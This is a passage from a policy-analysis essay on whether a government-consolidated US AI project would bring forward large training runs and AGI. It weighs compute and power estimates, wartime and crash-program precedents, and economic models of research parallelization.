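The table compares the project with the largest sites of November 2026 by power for computing equipment only. Without overhead, the project's two totals are 6.7 and 16.8 GW. The figures for existing and planned sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its data on computing capacity.

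| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1.04 GW | 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2 | 0.95 GW | 1.5 million |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 0.82 GW | 1 million |
| Meta Hyperion (planned, 2028) | 1.6 GW | 3.7 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin (planned, 2028) | 2.3 GW | — |
| National project, with the utilization factor | 6.7 GW | 27 million |
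| National project, without it | 16.8 GW | 27 million |

A single site for the project would need 6 times as much power as New Carlisle by the lower estimate and 16 times by the higher one. Even Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site in the database, would have about a seventh of the power in the higher estimate. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. If that continues, companies will have a site with 27 million H100-equivalents around April 2029, 16 months after Berg and Ho's date for the national project.

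Berg and Ho conclude that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips, and their case is reasonable at 7.4 GW. Utilities planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the project could take most of it. It could also expand a site already under construction. They calculate that raising the planned power to 7.4 GW at Abilene, Texas, would take about 2% of the state's generating capacity, and doing so at Homer City, Pennsylvania, would take about 6%.

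If the project needed 18.5 GW, the new gas plants would supply less than half of it. Expanding Abilene would take about 10% of Texas's generating capacity, and expanding Homer City would take about 29% of Pennsylvania's. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 GW of generation at about $8 billion, which implies $20 billion for 18.5 GW, so money would not be the obstacle. But they also count on requisitioning power from nearby plants, and the part of the Defense Production Act that allowed this has lapsed, so the project would be left with priority orders for turbines.

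The project could avoid much of this problem by leaving the chips where they are. Companies would install most of the 27 million H100-equivalents anyway, so they would already have arranged power for them. Epoch AI expects all American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, which would be enough for the project even at the higher estimate. The project would then have to train one model across many sites, which needs fast connections between them and creates more points of failure. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for power.

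### What later data change

Berg and Ho measure the project's lead against compute growth of fourfold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, companies would match the project's training run sooner, so its lead would be much shorter. The table assumes that the trend passes through GPT-4 in March 2023 and that the project's run takes place at the end of 2027.

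| Size of run | Lead at fourfold growth | Lead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP (spending calculation) | 17 months | 7 months |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP (headline) | 22 months | 11 months |
| 3 × 10^29 FLOP (chip-stock check) | 25 months | 14 months |

At fourfold growth, the headline run would be close to two years ahead, as Berg and Ho say. At fivefold growth, its lead would be less than a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold growth, and at sixfold the lead would be about four months.

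Growth may slow, however. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and companies can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely. If runs stopped getting longer after 2027 and nothing replaced that source of growth, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold. The project's lead would then be about 16 months instead of 11.

The United States is also on course to have far more chips than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the country will have almost 100 million H100-equivalents at the end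 of 2027, more than three times the 27 million in Berg and Ho's estimate.

A project that used all of these chips could do a training run of about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, some 20 months ahead of the fivefold trend. That is probably too optimistic, because the chips would need more than 40 GW even at Hyperion's planned efficiency. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 30% Berg and Ho assumed, but using the higher rate adds only about a month to the lead.

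Berg and Ho show no calculation for their four- to fivefold gain from consolidation, but the figure is reasonable given the newer data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half. Merging the five would have given OpenAI at most three to five times as much compute. Taking every AI chip in the United States would have given it about five to seven times as much.

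The gain from consolidation is shrinking, though, because OpenAI's share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI has recently quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's total has tripled. If both rates hold through 2027, giving OpenAI every American chip would multiply its compute only about three- to fourfold, equal to 9 to 12 months of growth at its current rate.

### Why two years of compute is not two years of AGI

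Berg and Ho think a national project could accelerate AI progress very substantially, but they forecast only the size of a training run, measured in compute. They don't say when AGI would arrive, with or without the project.

If compute accounts for about half of AI progress, getting the compute two years early advances AI by only about one year, and the one-year gain from consolidation advances it by about six months. The national project would have to use 2027 algorithms, while a company training a model of the same size in late 2029 could use 2029 algorithms. The project would also find fewer new algorithms during the training run, because the run would leave no chips for experiments.

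The whole project would save even less calendar time if AI had already sped up research. At an AI R&D progress multiplier of 3, it would save about six months instead of a year.

The lead also matters only if AGI requires a run of roughly this size. In *AI 2027*, training Agent-4 takes a fifth as much compute as Berg and Ho's run. A national run that finished in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in that scenario's race ending, would come too late to bring AGI forward. If AGI takes until the 2030s, the run could help more, but companies might have closed part of the gap by then.

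Berg and Ho raise several objections to their own estimate. One is that developers usually prepare for a larger run with a series of smaller ones, which can't easily be sped up with more money. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The project they describe would have to increase training compute by almost three orders of magnitude in about two and a half years.

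They also warn that a national project might begin during a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. The government would then have its strongest reason to pool compute just as the supply of new chips fell. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Such a war might therefore widen the American lead over China while delaying AGI in both countries.

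A large new buyer could also raise chip prices, an effect Berg and Ho leave out of their calculation. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute. If the project's orders raised prices by 30%, the same budget would buy 23% less hardware. At fourfold annual growth in compute, that would shorten the project's lead by about two months.

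### Whether the estimate is argued or asserted

Berg and Ho clearly explain the gain from consolidation. No single company has enough chips for a run of this size, but a government could combine several companies' chips. They are less clear about the rest of the two-year gain, which they attribute to national investment even though their own figures show that this investment roughly matches what companies would spend.

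Epoch AI states both speedups in years, so readers can test them without inferring a number. It also measures the project against a specific counterfactual, the growth of training compute without it. But the comparison favors the project, because the project's run uses every available chip while private runs use a fraction of a company's chips. The one-year speedup from consolidation is a fairer estimate of the effect of government action alone.

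Berg and Ho have good evidence for the number of chips, drawn from hardware prices, Nvidia's revenue and measured trends, and later data suggest that they were too cautious. Their evidence on power is weaker because of the utilization factor, though this casts more doubt on a single giant site than on consolidation. Their argument that pooling could bring a larger training run forward by about a year is therefore well supported. Concluding that AGI would also arrive earlier requires assumptions about algorithms and research that they don't make.

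## Wartime and crash programs as precedents

Situational Awareness and Berg and Ho's forecasts draw on the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the response to Covid. These programs got results quickly, but that alone doesn't show how much time the government saved. Nobody knows when an atomic bomb or a Moon landing would have come without the government, because no company was attempting either.

The table adds two programs that forecasters seldom cite. The figures for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The GDP shares for the other two are rough calculations from their budgets. Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid vaccine program, had about $18 billion, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers that could reason, had about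 ¥54 billion.

| Program | Duration | Peak share of GDP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | December 1941 to July 1945 | 0.4% | Atomic bomb |
| Apollo | 1961 to July 1969 | 0.4% | Moon landing |
| US energy research | 1974 to 2008 | 0.1% | Many technologies, no single goal |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 to 1992 | under 0.01% | Prototypes with few buyers |
| Operation Warp Speed | May to December 2020 | about 0.1% | Covid vaccines |

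The durations for the Manhattan Project and Apollo run from the government's full commitment to the first success. Both programs continued afterward.

### The slow start of the Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin just before Christmas 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and urged him to support the research. The economist Alexander Sachs was carrying the letter, but Roosevelt took more than two months to meet him. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt worried at first about funding, but he agreed the next morning and soon set up a committee.

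The committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The first transfer of funds, by February 1940, was $6,000, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Academic scientists did most of the work of 1939 and 1940 in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

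Money was part of the problem, but officials also had a scientific reason to hesitate. By March 1940, physicists had shown that the rare isotope uranium-235 splits when slow neutrons hit it. This made nuclear power seem possible, but a bomb would need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody could test for one without enriched samples. According to the Nuclear Museum, Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, feared the work would produce only power and be of little use in the war.

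British scientists changed his mind. Their MAUD Committee concluded that a sufficiently pure mass of uranium-235 would sustain a reaction with fast neutrons, and estimated how much a bomb would need. Atomic Archive recounts that Bush received a draft of the committee's report in July 1941. The full American effort began that December, 26 months after Roosevelt's meeting with Sachs, and led to a successful test 43 months later.

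Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped Einstein draft the letter, estimated that officials delayed the bomb by at least a year. If he was right, and the later work would have taken just as long, the test could have come by July 1944. Szilard had spent those years pleading with officials, so he was not a neutral judge, but his estimate is plausible. The British calculation was theoretical and needed little money, so an American committee that took the problem more seriously might have made it sooner.

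However, Szilard's estimate doesn't support the claim that a government project would speed up AGI. He was comparing a slow government with a quicker one, at a time when nobody else could pay for the work. A year's delay in federal funding mattered in 1940 because physicists were waiting for a few thousand dollars, whereas AI companies are not waiting for federal money in the same way. His experience could count against a government takeover, since he blamed the delay on the same kind of officials who would run one.

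### What the government supplied

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project, though they knew almost nothing about it. A private company would probably have run out of money or given up long before then.

This tolerance for cost let the project pursue several methods at once. In June 1942, a report to Roosevelt described four possible ways to produce the explosive material. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September, wanted to choose whichever would produce a bomb in the shortest time, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office. He ended up building plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium, and both led to working bombs. Building both cost more than choosing one, but the project could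 have continued if either had failed.

Groves later added a uranium plant called S-50. When the contractor said it could not build the plant in 90 days, Groves gave it 80. S-50 slightly enriched uranium that two other plants then enriched further, and together the three reached a level that none could reach alone. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, the physicist Philip Abelson recalls congressional testimony that S-50 shortened the war by seven days, at a cost of $25 million.

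This is a rare estimate of the time saved by part of a crash program, but it is weak evidence because Abelson was recalling someone else's testimony about the length of the war. S-50 took about 1% of the project's budget and addressed a known bottleneck, and the estimated gain was a week.

Central control could also waste time. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a novelist who wrote about an earlier atomic bomb argues that the Manhattan Project should have kept working on centrifuges to enrich uranium. He thinks another six months would have solved their engineering problems and led to a bomb in the spring of 1944. Groves instead chose gaseous diffusion, which needed membranes that took until 1944 to develop.

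The novelist is probably too confident, because engineers didn't have practical centrifuge plants until well after the war. But his objection would also apply to a merged AI project. If one organization controls the whole field, its wrong technical choice delays everyone, whereas separate companies can try different approaches. The Manhattan Project partly avoided this by paying for several methods at once.

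### How far the priority ratings went

Berg and Ho compare the Defense Production Act to the AAA priority rating that the Manhattan Project used to get supplies. Groves obtained the rating within days of taking command. When the head of the War Production Board resisted, Groves wrote the authorization letter for him to sign and said he would otherwise go to Roosevelt, according to a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge uranium plant.

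The Manhattan Project's AAA priority rating applied only to individual orders that needed it, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project. The project as a whole started at AA-3, the same rating as other war construction, because officials didn't want to draw attention to it. Its rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944, partly to keep up with a "gradual inflation of priorities" as other programs received higher ratings too.

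Even a high priority rating could not always get the Manhattan Project equipment quickly, because manufacturers of some critical goods worked to frozen production schedules that a rating could not change. To move an order forward, the project needed a directive from the War Production Board, and it obtained hundreds. The board also rationed steel, copper and aluminum among agencies. The project could therefore draw on a system that controlled much of American industry, while an AI project that relied on the Defense Production Act in peacetime would have to build much of that system first.

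The project's officers wrote that it could not have succeeded without its priority ratings, but they didn't estimate how many months the ratings saved. The ratings moved the project ahead of ships, aircraft and other war production. A national AI project would often compete with American AI companies for chips and turbines, so giving it priority would slow the rest of the industry.

### Apollo

Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and American astronauts landed on the Moon eight years later. The main obstacle was that the necessary equipment didn't exist yet. The Saturn V rocket accounted for $6.4 billion of the program's $19.4 billion cost. Apollo had no commercial customers, so the government paid for the development.

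Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% of GDP covers all of NASA, while the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak at 0.4%. In 1966, the peak year, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion, so if Apollo's share of GDP was 0.4%, NASA's would be about 0.6%. Using the 0.4% figure for Apollo alone would halve the budget of Berg and Ho's project.

Apollo also took five years to reach peak spending. Berg and Ho's project spends at the peak rate from its first year, which would be very fast even for a program with unlimited political support. Apollo's slower start would matter less if the project took over companies already spending at that rate.

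There is no good estimate of how much time Apollo saved. The Soviet Moon program was also a state project, so it can't show what private companies would have done. A private Moon landing might have come decades later or not at all. Apollo's speedup would then be enormous, but only because the private alternative was so weak.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed is a better comparison for AI because private companies were already developing vaccines when it began in May 2020. The government bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and paid for factories to start producing them during the trials. A company would normally wait for the results before spending so much on production, but here the government would have lost the money if a vaccine had failed.

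This saved time by letting two steps overlap, but researchers still had to wait for results. The large trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines began in late July and could not produce results until enough volunteers caught Covid. The first results came in November, and regulators authorized both vaccines in December. More money could pay for more volunteers, but it could not control how fast the disease spread among them. Training and testing a large AI model involve similar waits.

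Comparing Moderna and Pfizer gives a rough idea of what government money contributed. Moderna received federal money for development as well as orders for its vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own development and accepted only an advance order, worth almost $2 billion, yet regulators authorized its vaccine a week earlier. This suggests that a large company with a promising product may not need public development money to move quickly, though Pfizer might have moved more slowly without a guaranteed buyer.

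No estimate of how many months Operation Warp Speed saved is widely accepted. It mostly saved the time companies would otherwise have spent expanding production after their trials ended. Decades of earlier research, a new vaccine technology and a disease common enough for quick trials also helped make the Covid-19 vaccines faster to develop than the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years and is often used as the comparison.

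AI companies already take the risk of ordering chips and starting data centers years before they know how good the resulting models will be. Their suppliers may be more cautious. A government could give manufacturers a reason to expand by promising to buy gas turbines or memory chips even if the AI boom ended. Such a promise would be closer to Operation Warp Speed than a merger of AI laboratories would.

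### What sped up wartime production

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels, during the Second World War. The first ships took about eight months each to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Economists long treated the ships as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers and managers become more productive through experience.

For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found data on shipyard investment in the National Archives. Including it considerably changed the estimates of how much the workers had learned. He also found that part of the increase in productivity came from lowering quality. In an earlier draft, Thompson had reached a stronger conclusion about Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose largely alongside investment in equipment and a decline in quality. He measured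 quality by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures.

The distinction matters for a government AI project because it affects what extra money can do. If the gains had come only from experience, money would have helped mainly by letting the yards build more ships. But where better equipment made workers faster, government investment could speed up production more directly, which supports the case for state mobilization when producers are short of capital. The apparent speedup may still overstate how much faster the work became, since a yard can save time by building weaker ships.

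Evidence from other wartime industries is also mixed. Experience seems to explain about half of the fall in unit costs for military goods, while the other half follows a general trend over time. Doubling government orders would have given manufacturers more experience but could not have sped up that trend. Factories did become more productive when demand surged, especially those already using their workers and equipment intensively. This is some of the best evidence for mobilization, because it suggests that an industry near its limits can find ways to produce more.

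Field, an economist at Santa Clara University, doubts that these gains lasted. He finds that productivity in American manufacturing, after accounting for labor and capital, fell between 1941 and 1948. He argues that factories had become good at making a wartime mix of goods that nobody needed afterward. His finding is compatible with fast growth in munitions output during the war, which is more relevant to an AI project than the economy's later performance. But it means that a surge in one kind of production is poor evidence that mobilization makes a whole economy more innovative.

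The closest equivalents of Liberty ships for AI are chips and data centers. Shipbuilders could open new yards quickly and repeat a simple design thousands of times, but chip factories are far more complex and take years to build. AGI has no proven design to copy, so experience in mass production would help researchers mostly by giving them more computing power.

The speedup from wartime research is harder to measure. The U.S. Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other urgent projects. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that this spending influenced where Americans invented things, and in which fields, for decades, but they didn't measure how many months earlier radar or penicillin arrived because of it.

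### Programs that disappointed

Forecasters tend to choose famous precedents such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which are famous because they succeeded. Anyone who judged crash programs by these examples would overestimate how well such programs usually work.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the most relevant omission. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 to develop computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Researchers from eight competing companies worked together at a central institute in Tokyo, so the project is a partial precedent for merging AI laboratories. They focused on programs built from logical rules and on special hardware to run them.

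The project produced working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialized ones. Its approach to AI was also a poor route to general intelligence. By the time the project ended in 1992, it had trained many researchers but had not created the new kind of computer industry its planners wanted. The main obstacle was that nobody knew how to build a machine that reasoned well, and bringing rival companies together didn't solve that.

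The comparison with an AI Manhattan Project is somewhat unfair, because the Fifth Generation project cost only about $400 million over ten years and modern AI developers already have methods that work. But the Pentagon spent roughly $1 billion on its response, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which also fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence, and more funding might not have saved either program.

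A large budget isn't enough either, as the federal energy research program of the 1970s shows. After the 1973 oil embargo, the United States increased its spending on energy research, which averaged about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980 (in 2008 dollars), the same as Apollo's annual average. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war", but it had several, sometimes conflicting goals: more varied sources of energy, commercially viable technology and a cleaner environment.

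Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after energy prices had fallen and the Reagan administration had withdrawn its support. The government could pay for demonstration plants, but the fuel had to sell to private customers at a price that covered its cost. The Manhattan Project and Apollo did not need private customers, because the government was their customer.

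Government support was necessary for the American success in building an atomic bomb, but it was not sufficient. Gosling describes six countries that did significant research during the war, and only the United States built a bomb before it ended. France fell to Germany, and Britain lacked the resources for a full program and joined the American one. The German government never formed a coherent strategy, and Japan could not keep its program a high priority as shortages grew worse. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

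The Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, but that gap is not evidence of how long private companies would have taken, because the Soviet program was a government project too. It benefited from espionage and from knowing that a bomb could work. The gap shows how much difference money, safety from attack and an early start can make between two state projects.

### What carries over to AI

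The Manhattan Project and Apollo probably brought their technologies forward by years, if not much longer. The government created demand and supplied capital where there had been almost none of either. AI already has customers, and investors already pay for enormous computing clusters. A government AI project would start from a much faster private baseline, so the large speedups of the earlier programs should not be used as estimates for AI.

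Some wartime methods could still help. Priority orders might relieve shortages of particular equipment, and guaranteed purchases might persuade suppliers to build new factories. A government could also pay for several technical approaches at once, although competing laboratories already do this to some extent. Merging the laboratories would help most if their approaches worked better in combination, as the three uranium plants did. But it could slow progress if managers abandoned a good approach too early.

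AGI is also a less definite target than a bomb or a Moon landing. The Congressional Research Service considers the clear goals of those programs an important difference from energy research. An AGI project could aim for a milestone such as the superhuman coder, but officials might also want it to improve cyber defense, make AI safer and keep commercial services running. These goals could compete for the same chips.

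The historical programs also took time to organize. Groves was appointed to lead the atomic project nine months after the full effort began in December 1941, and Roosevelt gave final approval for building a bomb only in December 1942. Scientists continued their research in the meantime, so not all of this time was lost. An AI project could move faster by taking over existing companies and data centers. But in *AI 2027*, the American merger happens only five months before superintelligence, so if appointing a leader again took nine months, the project would still lack one when superintelligence arrived.

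## What merging the leading laboratories would gain

If five equally large AI laboratories merged, the new project would have five times the chips and researchers of any one of them, but its research would not go five times as fast. This is because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, researchers try their best ideas first, and each laboratory already knows much of what its rivals know.

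Fivefold is also about the largest gain a real merger could produce, since Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply a three- to fivefold gain for OpenAI.

### What the pooled resources could do

The merged project could put its chips into one larger training run, which is why Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would bring compute forward by about a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that, across past models, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, a run with five times the compute would add 10 or 11 points, about two-thirds of the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

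But most research chips aren't used for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024. A merged project could run five times as many experiments of the same size, but the extra ones would on average be less promising than those the laboratories already run.

The project may also have to choose between using its chips for more experiments and using them for a larger training run. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it is fairly close in size to the final run. If the project makes its final run five times as large, each experiment must also be five times as large, so with five times the research chips it can run only as many experiments as before.

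A merger could also stop laboratories from repeating one another's research. The gain depends on how much they already learn from each other. Suppose each of five laboratories makes ten useful discoveries a year, four of which are the same at every laboratory. Together they make 34 different discoveries (4 + 5 × 6), or 3.4 times as many as one laboratory. But researchers change jobs, publish papers and study competitors' products. If each laboratory already learns half of the 24 discoveries it didn't make itself, it ends the year with 22, and the merged total of 34 is only about 1.5 times as many.

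The merged project could then give new work to the people who had made the 16 duplicate discoveries in this example. If the same effort led to 16 new discoveries, the total would rise from 34 to 50, or 2.3 times what each laboratory had before. That is optimistic, because the project would have to find 16 more ideas as good as the first 34. Some duplication is also useful, since a second team that gets the same result confirms the first.

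### The parallelization exponent

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

rate of algorithmic improvement = (research effort)^λ × (current efficiency of algorithms)^(1 − β)

The parallelization exponent, λ, measures how much faster research goes when more people and machines work on it at the same time. If λ is 1, five times the effort makes research five times as fast, while if λ is 0, the extra effort makes no difference. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

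Multiplying research effort by k multiplies the speed of research by k^λ. A merger that increased effort fivefold would make algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast if λ = 0.4 and 3.1 times as fast if λ = 0.7.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a similar equation and describes λ as a possible "parallelization penalty", but doesn't estimate it. The most relevant numbers come from guesses and informal polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland collected for their takeoff forecast. The exponent that each one implies is the logarithm of the change in speed divided by the logarithm of the change in resources.

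| Change in resources | Estimated speed of research | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| One team gets 5 times as much compute | 1.5 times | 0.25 |
| Researchers get 10 times as much compute (poll of 185 people) | 1.2 to 2 times | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Frontier researchers lose 90% of their compute | 0.4 times | 0.40 |
| 30 times as many automated researchers share the same compute | 3 times | 0.32 |

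Each of these estimates varies either compute or labor, but a merger would increase both. If compute and labor each have a constant exponent, λ is the sum of the two, so 0.40 for compute and 0.32 for labor give a λ of 0.72. A value of 0.4 suits a merger that brings chips but few useful researchers, and 0.7 suits one that brings both.

Even 0.4 may be too high for chips alone, because it comes from a question about losing compute, and people seem to expect losses to matter more than gains. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60%, but ten times the compute would raise it only 1.18-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought frontier research depended more on compute.

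### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is 24 months from AGI, and a merger doubles the speed of its algorithmic research, which accounts for half of its progress. Compute accounts for the other half and keeps growing at its usual rate. Total progress is then (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 times as fast, so the laboratory reaches AGI in 16 months, eight months sooner.

This assumes that research stays twice as fast. In Jones's model it slows again, because a faster project uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that research effort grows about as fast. If so, λ and β are roughly equal, and a project with five times the effort would eventually have algorithms five times as efficient as otherwise. Its lead would then stop growing, at 12 × ln(5) / ln(3), or about 18 months of algorithmic progress.

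| λ | Speed of algorithmic research after a fivefold merger | Time needed if that speed lasts | Time needed if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 times | 16.5 months | 19 months |
| 0.7 | 3.1 times | 12 months | 17 months |

Once ideas get harder to find, λ matters much less. The merger saves five months if λ is 0.4 and seven if it is 0.7. The savings would be larger if research effort had a better long-run return. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that put the ratio of λ to β between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With ratios in that range, the lead could grow to between 21 and 33 months of algorithmic progress.

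The example also leaves out the larger training run. If compute normally quadruples each year, a fivefold jump equals 14 months of compute growth, or about seven months of total progress. In the simple case with doubled research speed, the remaining 17 months of work would take about 11 months.

But the merger would take time. Engineers would have to move code and data between incompatible systems, some researchers would quit, and managers would have to choose among five research programs. Suppose this disruption halves the laboratory's original pace for six months. It completes three months' worth of work in that time and, without the larger run, has 21 months' worth left. At 1.5 times the original pace, the remaining work takes 14 months. The total is 20 months, so the merger saves four months instead of eight. If only 12 months of work had been left at the start, the merger would have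 saved nothing.

These figures are illustrative, and the length of the disruption is invented. They also leave out any further speedup from AI, which would reduce the months a merger could save.

The estimate that the DPA plan in *AI 2027* would save 2.4 months in August 2027 is generous because it assumes that research speeds up as much as compute grows. Under the same formula with λ = 0.4, research would be only 1.4 times as fast, and the merger would save about 1.2 months.

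### Work that has to happen in order

Serial bottlenecks are one reason λ is below 1. With more chips, developers could test several methods at each size in the series of trial runs that comes before a very large run, but they would still need to understand the results before choosing what to try at the next size.

Berg and Ho's example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that such steps would slow a merged project, because they say only that trial runs were "perhaps" part of the reason for its slow training. Software faults and broken equipment can also delay a run, and more engineers might fix those sooner.

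Suppose that 40% of a research program's time goes to serial steps, which extra resources cannot shorten. Five times the resources would cut the other 60% to 12%, so the program would take 52% as long and be 1.9 times as fast, the same as at λ = 0.4. Unlimited resources could make it only 2.5 times as fast. For five times the resources to make a program 3.1 times as fast, serial steps could take only about 15% of its original time.

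Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that gives its most valuable team all of its chips instead of a fifth of them. They guess that today the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do unimportant work while people wrote the code for the next experiment. If superhuman AI coders wrote the code, the next experiment would be ready almost immediately, and the extra chips might make the team about five times as fast. Pooling chips would therefore speed up research more after AI had automated coding.

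Even so, faster coding has a limited effect on research as a whole. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies of OpenBrain's superhuman coder, Agent-3, do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fourfold figure an "uncertain best guess".

If so much extra coding labor makes algorithmic research only four times as fast, adding a few thousand engineers from rival companies would make little difference at that stage. Their best researchers might still help, because Agent-3 is weaker at deciding which experiments to run. In June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute, but its research would still slow by half if it had no human staff at all. The later a merger happened, the more its benefit would come from chips rather than people.

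### Whether labor can replace compute

The value of those chips depends partly on whether researchers can make progress with fewer of them. A larger or more capable research staff could design experiments more carefully and test ideas on smaller models. The better that works, the less a merged project gains from extra chips. But if every promising idea needs a large test, chips limit progress however many researchers there are.

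Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labor and compute can replace each other in research. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research, until at σ = 0 a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could check how strongly the laboratories shifted from staff to chips. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

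The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, depends on whether research needs total compute or experiments close to the size of a laboratory's largest models. Using total compute gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. Using the number of near-largest-size experiments a laboratory could run gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labor and experiments strong complements.

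In the first version, a merger that brings five times the chips and five times the staff raises total research effort fivefold whatever the value of σ, and λ determines how much faster research becomes. In the second version, if the project makes its final training run five times as large, it can do only as many near-frontier experiments as before. With σ at zero, the extra researchers would then not speed up algorithmic research at all. The project could avoid this by keeping its final run the same size, but it would lose the gain from a larger one.

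The data behind these estimates are poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third as large as training compute at every company in every year, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year suggests that research compute was closer to nine times as large as training compute, though the two figures may define research differently. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently in one check, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements.

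Cunningham and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and compute and measure each team's progress. It would be easier to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answer for doubling both would give an estimate of λ. If they said it would make research 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.58, and a fivefold merger would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

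*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In the AI Futures Project's model, each further improvement in AI's coding ability matters less because chips for experiments run short. The model leaves out the possibility that a project with abundant AI labor could get around this shortage by moving into research that needs fewer chips. Lifland gives this omission as one reason he expects somewhat faster progress than the model predicts. Moving into such research would also reduce the advantage of having a rival's chips.

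Companies are meanwhile using chips to run AI that does work people would otherwise do. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If a merged project had too few researchers, it could use the chips it gained from former rivals in the same way. If it had enough, it could use those chips for experiments.

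### Reasons to expect a larger gain

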